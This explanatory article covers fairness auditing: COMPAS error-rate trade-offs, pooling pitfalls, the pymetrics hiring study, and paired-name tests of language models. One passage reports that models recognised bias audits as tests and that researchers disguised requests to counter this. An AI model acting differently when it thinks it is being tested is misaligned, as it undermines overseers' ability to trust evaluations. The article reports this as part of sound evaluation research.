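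The EEOC has announced plans to rescind the Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Employers would still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, and workers could still sue.

### The COMPAS dispute

Selection rates say nothing about whether the tool was right. When auditors know the real outcomes, they can use other measures. The main ones are:

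- **Equal selection rates**, also called statistical parity: the tool selects or flags the same share of each group.
- **Equal error rates**: the false positive rate is the same for each group, and so is the false negative rate.
- **Calibration**: people with the same score are equally likely to have the outcome, whichever group they belong to.

Predictive parity is closely related to calibration but concerns only the people above the cut-off. It requires the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who are true positives, to be the same in each group.

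These measures conflicted in the case of COMPAS, the reoffending score mentioned earlier. Northpointe sold it to American courts, where judges used it to help decide matters such as bail and sentencing. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reports ProPublica's analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS's predictions were correct for 59% of White defendants and 63% of Black defendants, but the types of error differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants as low risk.

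Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, meaning that defendants labeled high-risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups. Other researchers showed that the scores were calibrated. ProPublica answered that a tool can serve judges well and still look very different to defendants, particularly those it wrongly labels as future criminals.

Both sides had described COMPAS correctly. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) checked the scores of 6,150 Black and White defendants in ProPublica's data. The scores were roughly calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at the proposed cut-offs. Error rates differed between the two groups across the whole range of cut-offs, including the higher one preferred by some critics, who had accused ProPublica of setting its cut-off too low.

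### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that this was a matter of arithmetic. Consider one group of N people:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who really have the outcome (here, who reoffend).
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of those people whom the tool misses.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of everyone else whom the tool wrongly flags.
- PPV is the share of flagged people who really have the outcome.

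The group contains pN people with the outcome, and the tool finds all but a fraction FNR of them. The number of true positives is therefore

TP = pN(1 − FNR)

By definition, PPV = TP ÷ (TP + FP), where FP is the number of false positives. Rearranging gives

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV

To get the false positive rate, divide FP by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome. N cancels, leaving

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

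If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.35 in both groups, with 1,000 people in each.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of those, people the tool flags | 325 | 195 |
| People the tool wrongly flags | 217 | 130 |
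| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 19% |

A judge can trust the tool's flags equally in either group, but an innocent person in the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged. A developer could raise the second group's false positive rate to 43% while keeping its false negative rate at 35%. The tool would then wrongly flag 303 people in that group, and its PPV there would fall to 39%, so a judge would have good reason to take those flags less seriously.

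In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. These figures are probably too high, because she used ProPublica's data processing. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in that processing that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also distorted the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

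A similar result holds for scores with no cut-off. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and people who do not have the outcome also get the same average score in both groups. They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Meeting them approximately requires something close to one of those two cases. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the software with a human judge would not avoid the problem.

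A gap in error rates can be larger than the theorem requires. If two groups have slightly different base rates, their error rates may need to differ only slightly, but a careless developer can produce a much larger difference. Base rates also need scrutiny. Studies of COMPAS use new arrests to measure reoffending, and if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the measured base rates will differ even where behaviour does not. A score could be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate the risk that Black defendants pose.

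Chouldechova also worked out how unequal error rates would affect defendants' sentences if a court added 12 months for everyone labeled high-risk. With the false positive rates in the table, people who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 5.2 extra months in the first group and 2.2 in the second, and predictive parity would not prevent this.

### How pooling hides a disparity

The choice of measure matters little if the auditor combines decisions that should be analyzed separately. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for each of two jobs.

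| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 700 (70%) | 500 (50%) | 0.71 |
| Job 2 | 400 (40%) | 600 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs together | 1,100 (55%) | 1,100 (55%) | 1.00 |

The selection rates for each job fail the four-fifths rule, and chance is very unlikely to explain either gap (z is about 9 for both). The pooled figures show no disparity because the two gaps run in opposite directions and cancel out. Applicants from group B are still at a disadvantage for the first job.

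Pooling results across jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose a tool selects 60% of applicants from each group for one job and 20% for another. If 800 people from group A apply for the first job and 200 for the second, and the numbers are reversed for group B, the pooled selection rates are 52% for group A and 28% for group B. An auditor who saw only those totals might wrongly conclude that the tool is biased. The employer may still need to ask why the groups apply for different jobs, but the tool's selection decisions did not cause the gap.

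For this reason, the EEOC advises assessing adverse impact job by job. A company that sells the same kind of tool to many employers can easily overlook this, since its records cover all of them.

### What happened across 1,746 real positions

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on pooling. It examines recommendations by pymetrics, the vendor whose company-funded audit was discussed earlier. The researchers' agreement with pymetrics gave the company no veto over their findings. The data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

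Applicants to these positions played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted anything below 0.5 as a rejection. On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. The employer made the final decision, but with about 2,400 applications per position, recruiters were unlikely to look at many people the model had not recommended.

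The results pass the four-fifths rule when pooled across all positions. The lowest selection rate among the four main racial groups, 52.5% for Black applicants, is 90% of the White rate of 58.3%. An earlier analysis by pymetrics had also pooled the data and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues instead tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the impact ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. They left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who reported their race.

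| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact | Adverse impact after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The 82 positions that remained after correction received 25.9% of all applications from Black people, because some of those positions were very popular. If Black applicants had been recommended for each position at the same rate as its most successful racial group, another 11,513 of their applications would have advanced. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications.

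Grouping the positions by broad occupation still hid disparities in individual positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, yet 15 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact before correction. Architecture and engineering was the only group whose combined impact ratios fell below 0.8, and they did so for both Black and Asian applicants.

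These disparities are substantial, especially as the games contain no names or other obvious signs of race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. They do not show that the employers broke the law. The researchers had no data on job performance, so they could not test whether the games predict it, or whether an equally useful model would have had less adverse impact. They also didn't know whom the employers eventually hired.

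Another serious limitation is that about 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected positions and people. That seems right for the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low, since people who report their race may differ from those who don't. The study also applied an American standard to applicants worldwide. Only 16% were known to live in the United States, and the country was missing for 54%. The results come from one vendor and one unusual type of test, so they may not hold for software that reads résumés.

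### Rejection by every employer

Group comparisons would miss a different harm, which Bommasani and colleagues call systemic rejection, in which one vendor's models reject the same person for job after job. Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. If each rejection were independent and happened at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would be about 3%. The researchers used a more careful baseline, built from the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to, and found more systemic rejection than it predicted at every number of applications.

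The study's headline figure is that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were rejected from all ten. Only 522 people made exactly ten applications, so this is about 21 people. The finding for four applications is more reliable because it is based on more than 35,000 applicants.

Part of the explanation is that the company reused a person's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against them for most of a year. It also used 42 of its models at more than one company, so an applicant to companies sharing a model would get the same score at each.

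The researchers also had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 models. Of the 939 people with usable results, even the least successful passed 52. But nobody applies for every job, and when the researchers restricted the simulation to jobs each person might plausibly have considered, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

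It is less clear how much of this comes from sharing a vendor. Employers using entirely different methods would often reject the same people, because some candidates are weaker than others. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, where rejections looked almost perfectly independent. But the experimenters had designed those résumés to be about equally appealing, which removes the differences in quality that would make real rejections cluster. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from that of real differences between applicants. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicant quality and that this affects their finding.

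### Small groups and many tests

A tool can disadvantage an intersectional group, meaning one defined by a combination of characteristics, even when it passes on each characteristic separately. Suppose equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men apply. The tool selects 40% of Black women and of White men, and 60% of Black men and of White women. Its selection rate is 50% for each race and each sex, but Black women have an impact ratio of 0.67.

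The EEOC's guidance does not require employers to compare these subgroups, on the grounds that a procedure with no adverse impact by race or sex is unlikely to have one against a subgroup. The pymetrics data gives some reason to doubt this. After correction, 8.5% of the positions tested showed adverse impact against Black women, a lower share than for Black applicants as a whole, but those positions received 43.8% of Black women's applications. Part of the increase arises because each subgroup is now compared with the most successful subgroup, whose rate is often higher than that of any race or sex as a whole.

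Each subdivision also leaves fewer people in each group, which makes disparities harder to detect. Suppose a tool selects about half of a very large group, and 30 people apply from a smaller one. The smaller group's selection rate would have to be about 18 percentage points lower for the gap to be significant in a z-test. That corresponds to an impact ratio of roughly 0.64, so a real ratio of 0.75 would usually go undetected. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 40%, an auditor needs nearly 400 people in each group. Many of the positions that passed in the pymetrics study may have had too few applicants for the test to detect a disparity.

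Ferrara argues that audits should report this uncertainty instead of comparing a single number with a threshold. His method uses a conventional significance test for large groups. For small groups it uses Bayesian inference, which expresses the result as a range of more and less probable values. It also identifies a "no-power zone", where a group is too small for the data to reveal a disparity of a given size. An auditor should report such a result as inconclusive. In the EEOC's example of 16 hires from 80 applicants and 3 from 20, the impact ratio is 0.75, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 2.3. The data are consistent with anything from severe discrimination against Black applicants to a strong preference for them. More data may settle the question, and the EEOC's regulations let agencies consider results from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure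 elsewhere.

Testing many groups or jobs creates the opposite danger. An auditor who runs 100 tests on unbiased tools, at the usual 5% level, should expect about five false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues addressed this with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the tests by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. With 100 tests, the limit is 0.0005 for the smallest p-value, 0.001 for the second smallest, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The auditor finds the last test in the ranking that meets its limit, then counts that test and all those ranked before it as evidence of a disparity. On average, no more than about 5% of these results should be false alarms.

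The correction also discards some real disparities. It removed 54 of the 136 positions with apparent adverse impact against Black applicants, but this does not show that those 54 are free of it. Whether to correct depends on the question. Someone estimating how many of a vendor's models are biased should apply the correction. A lawyer investigating one job because an applicant complained about it has run only one test, and can reasonably use the uncorrected result. If the lawyer had instead searched through hundreds of jobs for the worst one, the result would need correcting.

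### Choosing a measure and defending it

The auditor should begin with how a mistake affects the person being assessed. The false positive rate deserves the most attention if a flag brings a penalty, such as detention or a stopped benefit, and the false negative rate if it brings help, such as a nurse or a sepsis alert. Mistakes also affect other people, and Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag a future offender does from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much harm as wrongly flagging someone else. A court that accepts such a weighting should say so openly, because the weighting will produce more false positives.

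Auditors of hiring tools usually don't know which applicants would have done the job well, so they should compare groups' selection rates for each job and ask for separate evidence that the tool predicts performance. Equal rates would make less sense for a sepsis alert, which is meant to flag people who are ill, because some age groups get sepsis more often.

When staff see the score itself, it should at least be calibrated. Otherwise, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, staff have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. But calibration is a weak safeguard on its own. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) describes how someone can manipulate a score so that it appears calibrated by leaving out information, and compares this to redlining, the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. A lender could give everyone in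 a district the district's average repayment rate. The scores would be accurate on average, but the lender would still turn away reliable borrowers because of where they live.

The auditor should choose the measure, the comparison group and the level of analysis before seeing any results, and publish the reasons. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool will do badly on some reasonable measure and may do well on another. A company that can choose the measure afterwards will often find one that its tool passes. The audit report should also include results for the other main measures, so that readers can see any disparities the chosen one doesn't show.

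For the benefits-screening tool described earlier, the auditor could make the false positive rate the main measure, because someone whose payment is wrongly paused may lose their home. Under the audit's scope, no group's rate may exceed 1.25 times another group's. A minority that makes up 3% of claimants would account for about 120 of the 4,000 randomly checked claims, and perhaps 114 of those would be correct. If the tool flagged 10% of the correct claims, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate would run from roughly 5% to 16%. The auditor could not tell from that range whether the tool met the limit for this group, and would have to check more of the group's claims before giving a verdict.

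## How are language models audited for bias?

A scoring tool produces one kind of output for one purpose. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes text in reply to a prompt. People use the same model to screen résumés, draft letters and ask for legal advice. Auditors can't calculate a selection rate for most of these tasks. They also have to choose which uses to test, and a good result on one is weak evidence of how the model will perform on the rest.

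The company that builds a language model can't list all the model's uses in advance. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) distinguishes providers, who have limited foresight into how others will modify and use their models, from deployers, who build a model into a product such as a customer-service chatbot. A provider can test common tasks, but usually only the deployer knows the exact instructions its product sends to the model.

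The outputs also vary from run to run. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes a request for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT's interpretation varied, and how often it chose each meaning depended on the user's name. When the researchers asked for "some" projects instead of "5", the difference between the names disappeared. Auditors therefore need to compare multiple replies and test more than one wording of a request.

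Providers can also change a model without renaming it. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) therefore treats fairness audits of such models as valid only for a limited time, and repeats its tests on five models after five weeks.

### The paired-prompt test

Most auditors adapt the paired-applicant experiment described earlier. For a model that screens résumés, they proceed as follows:

1. **Write the task.** The prompt contains a job advertisement, a résumé and an instruction, as close as possible to what the employer's software would send.
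2. **Change only the group cue.** The auditor makes two copies that differ in the applicant's name and nothing else. Each group needs many names, because any single name may also suggest a social class or an age.
3. **Repeat.** The auditor runs many résumés and names, each in a new session so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
4. **Score the outputs.** A yes or no is easy to count. Free text needs a rating scheme and someone, or something, to apply it.
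5. **Compare within pairs.** The auditor calculates the gap between the groups, with an interval that takes account of the pairing.

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 pairs and asks the model whether to invite each applicant to an interview.

| | Black-sounding name: yes | Black-sounding name: no |
|---|---|---|
| White-sounding name: yes | 540 | 40 |
| White-sounding name: no | 20 | 400 |

The model accepts 58% of the White-sounding names and 56% of the Black-sounding ones. All the information about the gap comes from the 60 pairs in which the two answers differ. If b is the 40 pairs that favour the White-sounding name, c the 20 that favour the Black-sounding name, and n the total number of pairs, then

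gap = (b − c) ÷ n = 2 percentage points

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] ÷ n = 0.77 points

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.5 to 3.5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. An auditor who treated the paired résumés as 2,000 unrelated applications would get an interval from −2.3 to 6.3 points and wrongly call the test inconclusive.

The interval may still be too narrow. If the 1,000 pairs came from only 250 job advertisements, pairs for the same job would probably resemble each other, and the auditor would have less evidence than 1,000 independent pairs would provide. Auditors commonly correct for this by drawing advertisements at random, with replacement, keeping all the pairs for each one, and recalculating the gap. They repeat this a few thousand times to see how much the gap varies.

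The impact ratio in this example is 0.97, which comfortably passes the four-fifths rule. But because only the name differed, even a small gap points to disparate treatment. The test can also miss disparate impact. If a model lowers scores for career breaks, and more women than men have them, both copies of a résumé lose the same number of points and the test shows no gap. An employer needs selection rates from real applicants to find that kind of disparity.

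### Testing competence alongside bias

Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested free chatbots that a manager might use to review résumés. The audit covered 13 versions of eight platforms (ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Le Chat), because five offered both a fast mode and a slower "thinking" mode. Webster wrote three résumés: a strong one for a finance director's job, a decent one for a human resources manager's job and a weak one for a senior post in fraud prevention. Three experienced recruiters independently ranked them in that order.

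Webster put each résumé under 18 names, chosen to suggest Black, Hispanic or White men and women, and submitted every version three times in new chats. The chatbots rated each applicant from 1 to 100. A copy with the name blanked out served as the baseline.

The results had no consistent direction. Gemini's fast version rated the weak résumé about 8 points below the baseline when it carried a White woman's name, and 17 to 24 points below for the other five groups. Adding almost any name seems to have lowered the score. Le Chat's fast version rated White men about 6 points below the baseline for the HR job. Webster reports this as an effect of 6.9 standard deviations, a figure that is so high mainly because Le Chat gave nearly the same score every time.

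Webster then submitted each nameless résumé for the two jobs it didn't fit. For the HR job, ChatGPT's fast version gave the HR résumé 83, the fraud résumé 61 and the finance résumé 24. Grok gave them 92, 92 and 89. Grok had also shown no difference between names for the finance and HR jobs, which Webster calls an "Illusion of Neutrality" because Grok, like the lottery described earlier, barely distinguished between candidates.

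In another test, the models rated a résumé showing a career in restaurant service and no finance experience for the finance director's job. Grok gave it 15. When Webster filled a similar résumé with misused financial terms and a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital, Grok's rating rose to 92. The rating from Le Chat's slow version rose from 10 to 89.5. The fast versions of ChatGPT and Gemini gave both résumés low scores.

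Grok's score of 15 shows that it could reject a plainly irrelevant résumé. Three résumés and one prompt are too few to rank products, and the providers have since released newer models. But the mismatch and keyword tests take little effort to run, and a bias audit of any résumé screener could include them.

### Why recent audits disagree

Three audits from 2026 reached different conclusions about which applicants language models favour.

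Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs each, built from about 6,000 real American job advertisements. The models answered yes or no to whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-sounding names, and nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points, though two of those nine results were not significant after correction for multiple tests. Most of the later models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suspect that companies' efforts to steer their models after initial training overcorrected the original bias. They didn't test this, and their evidence of the original bias comes from a single model.

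Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage, again changing only the name. They found almost no evidence of bias, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models, most of them older, for bias in estimating salaries from résumés. The researchers made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men than for women in all ten combinations of model and role.

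| Audit | What differed between versions | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Yes or no to an interview | Later models favour Black-sounding names and women, or show no gap |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | Rating, yes or no, ranking | No gap survives correction |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, title, pronouns, affiliations, descriptive wording | Salary estimate | Men get higher estimates |

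The first two results differ less than they appear to, and both are consistent with small gaps that vary between models. Both teams tested Qwen3.5-397B, which favoured Black-sounding names by 1.0 point in Gao and colleagues' audit. Vohra and Ravikiran averaged their five models, so a 1.0-point gap in one model would move the average by about 0.2 points, too little for their test to detect. Their hiring ratings also favoured Black applicants very slightly before correction, by 0.047 points on a five-point scale.

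Keita and colleagues got a different result partly because they changed more than the applicants' identity. They described male applicants as "decisive" and sometimes as a "technical lead", and female applicants as "empathetic" and sometimes as a "people manager". When the researchers gave both genders the same descriptions on 300 of the résumés, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the senior role. Where they could detect this effect, it accounted for a third to three fifths of the full gap. The descriptions explained the rest, and an employer might reasonably pay a technical lead more than a people manager, whatever their sex.

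An audit's result also depends on the question asked. A model asked for a salary may reproduce the pay gap in its training text, whereas a question about an interview doesn't prompt it to do so. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split across ten tests of occupational gender bias on ten models. The models mostly favoured women when forced to choose, but tended to follow stereotypes when writing freely. In a version about social class, they chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 hiring decisions.

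Eight of the ten tests detected gender bias, but they differed on which models were most biased. Their agreement was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than chance. Adding six weaker models didn't improve agreement, which suggests that the tests measure different things. The other two tests, both widely cited, can now barely detect bias because most current models have learned to give the neutral answer. Each test had only 12 to 40 questions, so Guey and colleagues could have missed some weak agreement. Even so, coming top in one bias test isn't a good reason to choose a model.

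The way an audit signals a user's group can reverse its result, even when the question stays the same. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and the law. They signalled the user's race through a name, African American English, earlier conversations or an explicit label. When they used names, the average difference between responses to Black and White users was almost zero. Dialect and labels often did produce a difference, and for GPT-5.2's legal advice some cues suggested an advantage for Black users and others a disadvantage. Some of these differences may come from the wording of the dialect prompts, as with Keita and colleagues' descriptions. But real users reveal their race in all these ways, and an audit that uses only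 names would miss most of them.

### How ChatGPT treats users with different names

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI studied bias toward the person asking for help rather than toward a person being assessed. ChatGPT can remember a user's name from earlier chats, and at the time it had access to a name in about 15% of conversations. The researchers took 1.1 million real prompts from late 2023 and early 2024, removed personal details, and generated new replies to them under different names. They sorted the prompts into 66 tasks, such as writing a story, and compared six models.

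They wanted to know how often a pair of replies reinforced a harmful stereotype, for example by steering a woman towards nursing and a man towards medicine. Random variation will produce some pairs like this even if the name has no effect, and about as many pairs the other way round. The researchers therefore subtracted one from the other:

net rate = share of stereotyped pairs − share of reversed pairs

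If ChatGPT read "ECE" as education half the time regardless of gender, it would choose education for the woman and engineering for the man in 25% of pairs, and the reverse in another 25%, so the net rate would be zero.

For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% for every model on a random sample of chats. The rate was highest for story-writing, where it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in the quality of replies by gender or race. Gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as common in models tested before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers.

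These rates are small, though ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users. The study's great strength is that it used real requests, but it tested only the first message of each conversation. Because it paired the same prompt with both names, it also couldn't measure the effects of differences in how people write or what they ask about. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* adds that the study focused on English, common American names, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. Outsiders can copy the method, but they can't check the result because the conversations are private.

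OpenAI has since made a version of the study part of its routine testing. The test described in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compares replies to male and female names on more than 600 prompts that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. GPT-5.4 Thinking did about as well as its two predecessors or slightly better. Because these prompts produce bias about ten times as often as ordinary ones, OpenAI divides the score by ten to estimate bias in normal use. That ratio may not hold for a newer model, which could have its worst biases on prompts that GPT-4o mini handled well. The published test also leaves out race.

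For the same model, OpenAI took recent conversations, stripped of identifying details, and had the new model rewrite the last reply. It used this more realistic test for banned content and deception, but reported no such results for bias. (A later section explains how companies can analyse live conversations while protecting privacy.)

### Using a model as the grader

Eloundou and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade millions of pairs of replies, which were too many for people to read. At first they labelled which reply had gone to a woman and which to a man, and GPT-4o rated nearly any difference as a harmful stereotype. It often gave the same rating after they swapped the labels, which is contradictory. They then hid the labels and had GPT-4o judge which reply, if either, would be the stereotypical one for each gender. They also presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because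 the order affected the ratings.

To check GPT-4o's grading, the researchers asked a diverse group of paid volunteers to rate a sample of public prompts and replies (50 pairs for gender). The table shows the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the volunteers' average ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

| What GPT-4o and people rated | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 |
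| Stereotypes, Asian and White names | 0.75 |
| Stereotypes, Black and White names | 0.67 |
| Stereotypes, Hispanic and White names | 0.34 |
| Which reply uses simpler language | 0.48 |

GPT-4o was a good substitute for human graders on gender but a poor one on stereotypes about Hispanic users, so the study's low figures for racial bias deserve less trust than those for gender. Graders from the Llama and Claude families weren't substantially better overall, so replacing GPT-4o with one of them wouldn't have solved the problem.

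Human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. Non-expert raters may miss differences in technical vocabulary, and averaging ratings can hide disagreement about what is harmful. An auditor should still publish the grader's agreement with human raters separately for each group and each kind of judgement, because a grader that works for one can fail for another, and a single overall figure would hide this.

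Averages can also hide problems in the text a model writes. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries by four models. Changing the name on a résumé left the facts in the summaries largely stable but subtly altered the praise and criticism, mostly in extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process with another model as judge, this made decisions less stable without consistently favouring one group. An auditor who compared only average outcomes might see no bias, even though a different name could have changed an individual's result.

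### Political slant

AI companies also use "bias" to mean political slant in what a model says about public issues. A model can have this slant without treating any group of users differently. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from the company's view that ChatGPT shouldn't lean in any direction. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, the company wrote 500 prompts, and a model graded the answers from 0 to 1 on five kinds of slant, including stating political opinions as the model's own and presenting only one side. In an example reported by The Decoder, an answer that openly agreed with a criticism scored 0.67, and one that set out several views scored 0.

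OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was 30% less biased than earlier models and that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias. Emotionally charged prompts drew the most biased answers. OpenAI itself designed the prompts, the definition of bias and the grader, mainly for American politics. A balanced answer may also mislead if the evidence favours one side.

Anthropic uses a method closer to the paired-prompt test. It sends its models requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives and compares the help they give. When it checked its Claude grader against GPT-5 on 250 prompts, the two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one was polite but didn't do what the user had asked.

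### Do prompt tests predict behaviour in real use?

The main objection to all these tests is that a model may behave differently when it handles real people. One experiment strongly supports this. According to Keita and colleagues, when Karvonen and Marks (2025) added realistic detail to a hiring prompt, simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, a gap that a test with a bare prompt would have missed.

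Models can also recognise when they are being tested for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of one application under names from four racial groups, and the models ranked them as tied every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described this kind of comparison as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. Recognising the test may not have caused the ties, because the models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, and the instructions allowed ties between identical candidates. But a test that always ends in a tie can't reveal a preference even if the model has one.

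To fix this, they spread the names across applications of differing quality, so that no single request looked like an audit. The models then mentioned fairness or bias only 2% of the time. These disguised rankings showed no racial gap, and a larger follow-up ruled out a hiring penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid. The models also gave much the same results when they had to submit decisions through a software command, as they would inside an employer's system. This is some of the best evidence that a finding of no bias can carry over to a more realistic setting, at least in tests that use names.

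Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to test their method. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less. Being listed first raised a candidate by about 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect they measured. An auditor who always listed one group first could mistake this effect for demographic bias.

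*AgentFairBench* (2026) tests models as agents that take actions, such as shortlisting someone, instead of just giving opinions. Only 4 of its 34 results remained statistically significant after correction, and in all four the names suggesting White men scored lowest. This broadly resembles Gao and colleagues' finding for later models. *AgentFairBench* describes the direction of these results as the claim most likely to fail in a replication.

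There is also evidence that tests on real conversations can forecast behaviour after release. OpenAI reports that its method of rewriting past replies could predict whether a new model would show very large increases in unwanted behaviour. But that evidence concerns problems such as banned content, and a gap of one or two points between groups would be much harder to forecast.

None of these hiring audits compared its results with what happened to real applicants when an employer used the same model. Until one does, prompt tests are best for finding specific faults in a specific set-up. An employer should test the product it will use, with its own instructions, job advertisements and output format, and repeat the test whenever the employer or the provider changes something. A test that finds no bias in the bare model using someone else's prompt is weak evidence that the employer's own screening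 is fair.

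## How can bias be tested when group membership was not recorded?

To measure a disparity, an auditor has to know which group each person belongs to, but organisations often have no record of it. In the pymetrics data, the largest set of real hiring decisions that researchers have studied, race is missing for 60% of applicants and gender for 52%. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 6% of LinkedIn's American members have reported their race in a voluntary survey.

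Privacy and discrimination law explain some of the gaps. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) explains that American law forbids lenders to discriminate by race but generally bars them from recording it, except for mortgages. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health (which covers most disabilities) or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Consent is one exception, but people must give it freely, and job applicants may fear that refusing will count against them. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a hiring company generally can't rely on consent.

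Employers are also cautious about asking candidates for their group membership, because candidates may find the questions intrusive and the answers may reveal a disparity that the employer then has to explain. Pymetrics let each client decide whether to allow the questions. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings may discourage companies from collecting such data or sharing it with researchers.

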